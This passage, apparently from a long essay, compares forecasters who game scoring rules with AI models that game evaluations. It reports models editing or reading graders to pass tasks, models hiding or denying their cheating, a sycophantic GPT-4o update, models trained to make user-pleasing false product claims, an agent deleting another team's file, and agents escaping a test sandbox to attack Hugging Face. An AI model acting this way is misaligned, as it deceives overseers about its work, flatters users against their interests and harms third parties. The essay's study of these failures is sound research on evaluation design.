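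Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because one of them will have been lucky. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error of the two ratings overlapped, so the gap was only statistical noise. This is right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting noise. The margins were roughly 21 points either way. If those are ordinary 95% margins, the highest rating among 27 identical copies would on average be about 21 points too high.

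A better reply is that the advantage from luck shrinks as the published model collects more votes, because the new votes don't systematically favour it. If it collects nine times as many new votes as it had when the developer chose it, the 21 points shrink to about two. Arena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and that the gain then falls towards zero. Singh and colleagues estimated a much larger gain from a simulation, but their paper gives it as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers chose.

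Singh and colleagues and Arena still disagree about who could do this. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena says it published its rules in March 2024 and let any developer test as many versions as the site could handle. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the resulting model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

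Private testing also gives developers a lasting advantage, because when the versions really differ, it finds the one that visitors like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since it helps developers identify their best models. But the voters' favourite may not be the best for other purposes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of the site's data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard.

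If anyone is gaming the score in this case, it is the developer. Every version may answer each prompt as well as it can. Testing 27 versions also fits ordinary development, in which a company compares several candidates to learn which one people prefer, so the number alone doesn't show that Meta was trying to inflate its rating.

### Training on users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

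Users judged each response by how it struck them at the time, like television viewers who forgive a wrong forecast of rain. Their ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but OpenAI acknowledges that they can also favour agreeable responses.

OpenAI's checks before the release made the problem harder to see. The company tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A second test could have caught the flattery only by measuring something that users' approval missed.

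OpenAI's admission includes a plausible mechanism but doesn't isolate the cause. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. Its release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and it didn't report how often the model flattered users before and after the update. Training two copies of the model, one with the user ratings and one without, would show how much the ratings contributed.

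Outside testers have since begun to measure flattery. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a sycophancy score of 17.0%. A released model's score doesn't show what caused the behaviour, but a developer who ran such a test on each new version would notice a sudden increase.

### Models that can reach the grader

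Many tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use a computer, end with a program that checks the work. If an agent can alter the program or find the answer it checks against, the agent can pass without doing the task. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking. A forecaster who keeps the rain gauge can cheat in a similar way by altering the readings, and a proper score doesn't prevent either kind of cheating.

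METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, which would be about 30% of runs. On one of those tasks, the model cheated every time.

A likely reason for the difference is that the model could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. METR suggests that this made the program easier to get around and may also have drawn the model's attention to that possibility. But the research tasks were also harder, and METR gave the model different software to work with. Hiding the scoring program in half of the runs would separate these explanations. The true rates may be higher, since each of METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs missed cases that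 the other found.

Confusion about the task explains some of the cheating but not all of it. METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. On the task where METR told o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. When the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

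METR had also paid people according to their scores on its tasks, and it knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated. Earlier audits had found cheating in less than 4% of successful attempts on such tasks, so a developer who relied on them would have badly overestimated what the models could do.

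Instructions worked better here than they had for METR. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest warning, which listed forbidden actions and gave automatic failure as the penalty for cheating. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more under an instruction against it. Kouremetis also found that the models shifted from one kind of cheating to another.

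Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 20 recent models. Gray Swan ran each one through 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which it cheated. The table shows some of the results, including those Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

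| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's result. But chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom, so a model can be capable without cheating often. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

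The rates aren't comparable with METR's or Kouremetis's, because Gray Swan uses different tasks and a broader definition. In one of its scenarios, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent followed the literal instruction and harmed the other team, but it didn't tamper with a score. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

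These tests give the models no reward for a high score. METR infers that models learn to cheat during training, where cheating does earn a reward, and carry the behaviour over to similar tasks. But other factors also influence them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

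Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests they weren't responding only to what the score rewarded. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. Vaid varied what the agents saw and kept other things the same, so these differences are good evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating.

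Agents have already caused harm outside a test while trying to pass it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated system where they were taking a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Developers can monitor for cheating during training and penalise it, but METR warns that this also rewards cheating the monitor can't detect. A low measured rate may therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it cheats less visibly. METR would prefer developers to repair the scoring program each time they find a weakness, so that the model gains nothing from that cheat. Brier took the same approach, but developers have to do this across thousands of tasks, whereas a weather office had only one formula to repair.

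### Models as forecasters

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) urge caution about claims that language models match or beat human forecasters, citing two kinds of problem.

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Researchers who don't want to wait for events can test a model on questions whose answers are already known. But the answers may be in the model's training data, or a search engine may return a page that someone edited after the forecast date.

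A proper score can't detect leakage. Suppose a crowd has an average Brier score of 0.15 on 100 past questions. A model also averages 0.15 on 80 of them, but it has seen the outcomes of the other 20 and correctly reports 0% or 100% on each. Its overall average is 0.12, so it seems to forecast better than the crowd. Its 20 perfect reports are honest, but they give no information about how well it would forecast next year's events.

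The choice of questions can also leak information about the answers. Someone who writes questions about last year tends to remember the events that made the news, so a question about whether an obscure minister would resign is a clue that the minister did.

Paleka and colleagues also point out that good results on a test may not carry over to real forecasting. Suppose a third of the questions depend on the same election. A model that leaned towards the winner will do well on all of them, but this is closer to one successful forecast than to dozens. Similarly, a model that copies the market prices on ForecastBench will have nothing to copy when a government asks about an event nobody is betting on.

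Leakage matters even more when developers train a model on forecasting questions. Rewarding the model with the Brier score on past events reinforces remembering the outcome, or finding it in a search, as readily as good reasoning. The experiment with random draws avoided this problem because a computer generated the outcomes, so no text could have contained them. Training with the Brier score produced well-calibrated predictions there, but the model had 10,000 separate examples of the same simple kind to learn from.

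Developers can rule out leakage by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. But they then have to wait for the answers, and a model that forecasts a year ahead may be out of use before anyone can score it.

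## How far the inference from forecasters to models goes

Forecasters and language models differ so much that a resemblance in their behaviour proves little by itself. To use one as evidence about the other takes an argument, which could run as follows:

1. Forecasters changed their reports, or the records used to check them, when a score rewarded the change.
2. The direction of the change came from the score and not from the forecasters' characters.
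3. Evaluations of AI models share the relevant features of those scores.
4. Developers optimise models against evaluations at least as hard as forecasters ever worked to improve their scores.
5. Models will therefore depart from what evaluators want in the same directions.

Even if every step of the inference holds, it supports a conclusion only about the direction of the effect. We can't use it to estimate how often models will game an evaluation or by how much.

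### Whether gaming was common

The documented cases are a biased sample, because people write about forecasters who gamed a score and rarely about offices that used a flawed score for years without trouble. Suppose 20 organisations use an improper score and forecasters exaggerate in two of them. If researchers study only those two, the published record will look the same as if all 20 had the problem.

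Several cases also show only that forecasters had an incentive to game their score. The flu forecasters whom Bracher examined had not fully exploited their contest's score, and Finley's tornado forecasts lowered the score he published. The clearest admissions of gaming come from contest entrants, who broke no rules and had little reason to be embarrassed. A government forecaster who withheld a warning to improve a score would have far more to lose by admitting it, so the lack of such admissions is weak evidence that no one has done this.

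The cases therefore show that some forecasters game scores, but not that a typical forecaster does. This limit matters less for models, because testers can run a model many times and count how often it games the score.

### Whether the score set the direction

In most of the weather cases, something besides the score had an influence in the same direction. New radars, the criticism after Joplin and The Weather Channel's editing software may each explain part of what happened. Cases in which the people stayed the same are better evidence. One basketball contestant prepared a plain entry and a gambling one from the same predictions, so character can't explain the difference between them. Late Bitcoin orders largely stopped when Polymarket changed how it settled its bets.

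But the direction in which forecasters distort their forecasts depends on how the score turns into a reward, as well as on the scoring formula. Under the Brier score, a risk-averse forecaster who is paid according to the score shifts their forecast from what they believe towards 50%, while a contestant who has to finish first shifts it towards 0% or 100%.

Developers usually know how scores turn into rewards for their own models, which gives them an advantage over anyone studying forecasters. However, the same score, such as the Brier score, can favour different behaviour in training than in choosing which version to release. During training, the algorithm responds to rewards over many attempts, so a proper score favours honest reports. If the developer then releases whichever of 30 versions did best on a short forecasting test, that choice favours versions whose gambles paid off, as a contest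 would.

### Evaluations that score actions

Most of the exact results about forecasters are about forecasts that give a single probability. Many evaluations of AI agents score what the agent did, so issuing a tornado warning is a closer comparison than giving a probability of rain. The results of training can also be harder to predict when actions are scored.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four cups, one of which hides a red cylinder. An agent has lifted two cups without finding it. The agent has a 50% chance of being right if it guesses now, but it will know the answer if it lifts one more cup. A score for the final answer therefore favours lifting another cup, even with a small deduction for time.

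Yet models often guess in such situations. Sin and colleagues had three models list the remaining possible answers before each action. When the evidence was insufficient and the model's own list contained several answers, the models still committed to one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and task. Training them on the final answer alone lowered their accuracy on average.

Calculating the best strategy would not have predicted this, because the best strategy was the one the evaluators wanted. It was hard to learn because a lucky guess scored as much as a well-supported answer, and a careful search that ended in a wrong answer got no credit for its good steps. Sin and colleagues therefore tried scoring each action by the evidence available at the time. A guess between two cups scored about −7 whether or not it was right, and lifting another cup scored about zero. After this training,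 the models answered against their own lists on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

Guessing too early was inconsistent, in Murphy's sense, with what the models had written. But it lowered their expected score, so it wasn't gaming. It was closer to a forecaster writing "rain tomorrow" when they believe the chance of rain is 70%.

Agents also have many more options than forecasters. A forecaster who wants a better Brier score on a question can usually change only one number, and anyone can work out whether to raise or lower it. An agent with a computer might edit the test, look up the answer or delete another team's file. The forecasting cases suggest looking for easy ways to pass the test, but they don't show which one the agent will find.

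### Professional norms and selection without intent

Norms and a sense of public duty restrain some forecasters from gaming their scores. The weather offices in Denver and Jackson accepted lower scores because they thought their warnings were right. Sempere and Lawsen report that people on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open disapprove of maximising accuracy at other forecasters' expense, though the two warn that this might change.

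Models get much more scored practice than people do. Damani and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 questions, which would take a forecaster about 55 years to answer at one a day. Most forecasters also have reasons besides their scores to do their jobs well, while a training algorithm adjusts a model only according to the rewards that developers set.

Norms offer less protection if nobody has to decide to game the score. Lagerros (2019), in *Unconscious Economics*, distinguishes three ways incentives affect behaviour. People may pursue a reward deliberately, or drift towards whatever has worked before without noticing why. The third is selection, where people who already behave in the rewarded way displace those who don't. If a video site pays by the view, creators with a taste for sensational titles will gain influence even if nobody changes how they write titles.

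The same thing could happen in a weather office. Suppose 100 forecasters work under the linear score. Half always report what they believe, and the other half round to 0% or 100% out of habit. Each year the ten worst scorers leave, and their replacements have the same mix of habits as those who stayed. If there are enough forecasts for luck to even out, the number of honest forecasters falls from 50 to about 44 after one year and 38 after two. After seven years none remain, even though nobody has changed how they forecast.

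The same process would remove people who round their forecasts under the Brier score, so a proper score can favour honesty even if nobody understands the formula.

Sempere and Lawsen describe a similar risk for generosity: over time, forecasters who keep information to themselves may displace those who share it.

Reinforcement learning resembles the unnoticed drift that Lagerros describes, and a developer's choice among finished versions of a model resembles the turnover in the office. Neither process requires models to intend anything, although some models have written out plans to cheat. But both can favour only behaviour that sometimes occurs.

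Developers can also train models not to game tests by rewarding honesty and penalising cheating, and some capable recent models rarely cheat in tests. Harder optimisation therefore doesn't always lead to more gaming, because the result also depends on what the developer optimises for.

### Sempere and Lawsen's comparison with AI

Sempere and Lawsen compare the problems of forecasting platforms with two problems in AI. The first is *reward specification*, or writing an objective that captures what the designer wants. The second is the *principal-agent problem*, which arises when one party relies on another with its own aims. Sempere and Lawsen divide the creation of a forecasting system into three steps, each of which can go wrong.

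| Step | Example of a failure | Closest AI problem |
|---|---|---|
| Society sets up a system to get accurate probabilities | The most accurate Ebola forecast may not be the one that leads to the fewest deaths | Reward specification |
| The system chooses a score | A forecaster scored against others gains by misleading them | Reward specification |
| Forecasters pursue their own rewards | A forecaster discounts a "no" that could only come years later | Principal-agent problem |

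They also relate the first two steps to what AI researchers call outer alignment, and the third to inner alignment, meaning whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers chose.

The division is useful because the remedies differ. If the score is wrong, the organiser should change the formula, but if forecasters care about something other than the score, a better formula won't help unless the organiser also changes what they gain from scoring well. Sempere's earlier outline gives the example of PredictIt, where high fees and limits on bets can mean that even traders who know the right probability don't earn enough from correcting a wrong price to make it worthwhile.

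Sempere and Lawsen classify Good Judgment Open's improper score under principal-agent problems because it leads forecasters to misreport. That classification is doubtful, since a forecaster who believed 10% and reported 74% to improve that score would be doing exactly what the formula rewarded. In AI, this would normally count as a failure of specification.

Sempere and Lawsen claim only "partial similarities" between forecasters and AI systems. They point out that a platform doesn't train its forecasters from scratch, and that people are "merely repurposed or incentivized". They also suggest testing alignment methods on human forecasters. This could work well for finding flaws in a score, since people are inventive, but less well for predicting what training does to a system that starts with no beliefs.

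### Whether a model has a judgment to depart from

A forecaster who games a score first forms a private estimate, say 70%, and then reports a different number, say 100%. A model that reports 100% after training may still represent the chance as 70% internally and have learned to overstate it. Or training may have changed its internal estimate along with its report. The model's answers would look the same in both cases, but in the second, a developer who searched inside the model would not find a separate estimate of 70%.

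A human forecaster who treats a flawed score as feedback may also come to believe the exaggerated numbers. But people form beliefs in many settings where nobody scores them, while training shapes nearly everything a model does.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a gap. In their experiment, an assistant helped users shop. The information it had about a product confirmed a feature the user wanted, ruled it out or didn't mention it. They compared small models before and after training that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

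| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature isn't mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The shift was in the direction a pleased customer would reward. Liang and colleagues estimated what the models believed by asking them multiple-choice questions and recording the probability they gave to each answer. The absolute value of the correlation between these probabilities and the models' claims fell by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues concluded that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

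This resembles a forecaster who shades a report to please an audience. But a multiple-choice answer is also a kind of report, and it may have changed less only because the training rewarded conversations and not multiple-choice answers. The experiment therefore can't show that the probabilities were what the models "really" believed.

Other researchers look inside the model with a probe, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from the network's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a model's stated probabilities with a probe's on forecasting questions. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe's.

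Better calibration alone doesn't prove that the model believed 70%. A table that replaced every stated 93% with 70% would also improve calibration, without using any information from inside the model. A stronger test would check whether the probe could separate right answers from wrong ones when the model had stated the same probability for both, and whether the model used that information for anything else.

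Probes have found hidden information in other settings too. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), probes did better than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls such findings "a readout failure", in which a model contains a useful signal that its output doesn't express.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small set of internal components that raise a model's stated confidence whether or not its answer is right. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it concerns what causes the stated confidence. But the models had already undergone instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches them to follow requests, so we can't tell from this result which stage created the components.

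Some evidence suggests that training also changes more than the words a model uses to state its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier findings that a model's next-word probabilities are usually well calibrated at first and that later training makes their calibration much worse. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that training models to predict their own accuracy raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of that rise may come from how confidence was measured, because the untrained models stated theirs in words, while the researchers used a probe to read the trained models' confidence. Still, training may create a self-assessment in a model as well as reveal one that was already there.

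A model may not have formed a judgment before it starts writing. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to act or abstain and give a reason. The probes agreed best with the stated reasons after the models had written out their reasoning, and showed no comparable agreement beforehand. The models seem to have constructed their reasons as they wrote. This result is about reasons, not probabilities, but it suggests that researchers probing for a model's judgment also have to choose at what point to do it.

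A good test would start with a model and an internal signal that predicts outcomes. Researchers would first show that changing the signal changes the model's behaviour, such as which bets it accepts. They would then train one copy with the Brier score and another with the linear score. If the linear copy learned to report 100% while its signal stayed at 70% and still governed its bets, that would be close to hedging in the human sense. If the signal also moved to 100%, the score would have changed the model's judgment as well as its report, and a lie detector for models would not flag the report.

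### What the forecasting cases add to general theory

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Each has a counterpart among the forecasting and AI evaluation cases.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses good luck | A developer publishes the best of many equally good versions |
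| Extremal | A relationship that usually holds fails at extreme scores | An office has few false alarms because it hardly ever warns |
| Causal | The evaluator's own action changes the measure but not the goal | A new way of measuring lead time makes warnings look earlier |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A bettor heats a thermometer |

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, look for what such failures have in common. One example is Hanoi in 1902, where officials paid residents for rat tails and some residents began breeding rats. They argue that a pressure towards failure arises when a measure has consequences for those it judges and they can improve it without serving the goal. Intention isn't necessary. The pressure doesn't always cause failure, because other forces may hold it back, including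 pressure on whoever set the measure. For example, a developer whose model scores well but disappoints customers has a reason to fix the evaluation.

The damage to expect from pushing a measure too far depends partly on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether the result is merely useless or harmful depends on how likely very large gaps are. An agent that can edit its own test can create such a gap by getting a perfect score without doing any work.

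Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem about measures that omit some of what matters. When resources are limited, maximising such a measure eventually drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. Neth argues that this will leave things worse than at the start if something omitted matters enough. But the theorem describes only the end state, not how quickly things get there.

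In the forecasting cases, we can work out from a score's formula the direction in which a given reward pushes a report. Of the lessons from forecasting, this one carries over best to models, provided that the score, the reward and the available choices are the same.

The cases also show that forecasters can change their behavior much less than they would if they cared only about the score. An office that cared only about its false alarm ratio would warn of almost nothing. After 2011, American forecasters gave advance warning of fewer tornadoes, but still about half of them. Whatever caused the decline, other considerations kept the share well above zero. Models may have weaker or different restraints, so the size of the change in humans is a poor guide to how much models would change.

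The speed of change varied even among people. Oklahoma City's scores improved sharply in the first year of its storm surveys, but the selection in the imaginary weather office took seven years. AI developers can run thousands of scored attempts in much less time. Neth gives two more reasons for concern about AI: developers often apply a lot of optimisation pressure, and a widely used system can spread the harm much further than one person could.
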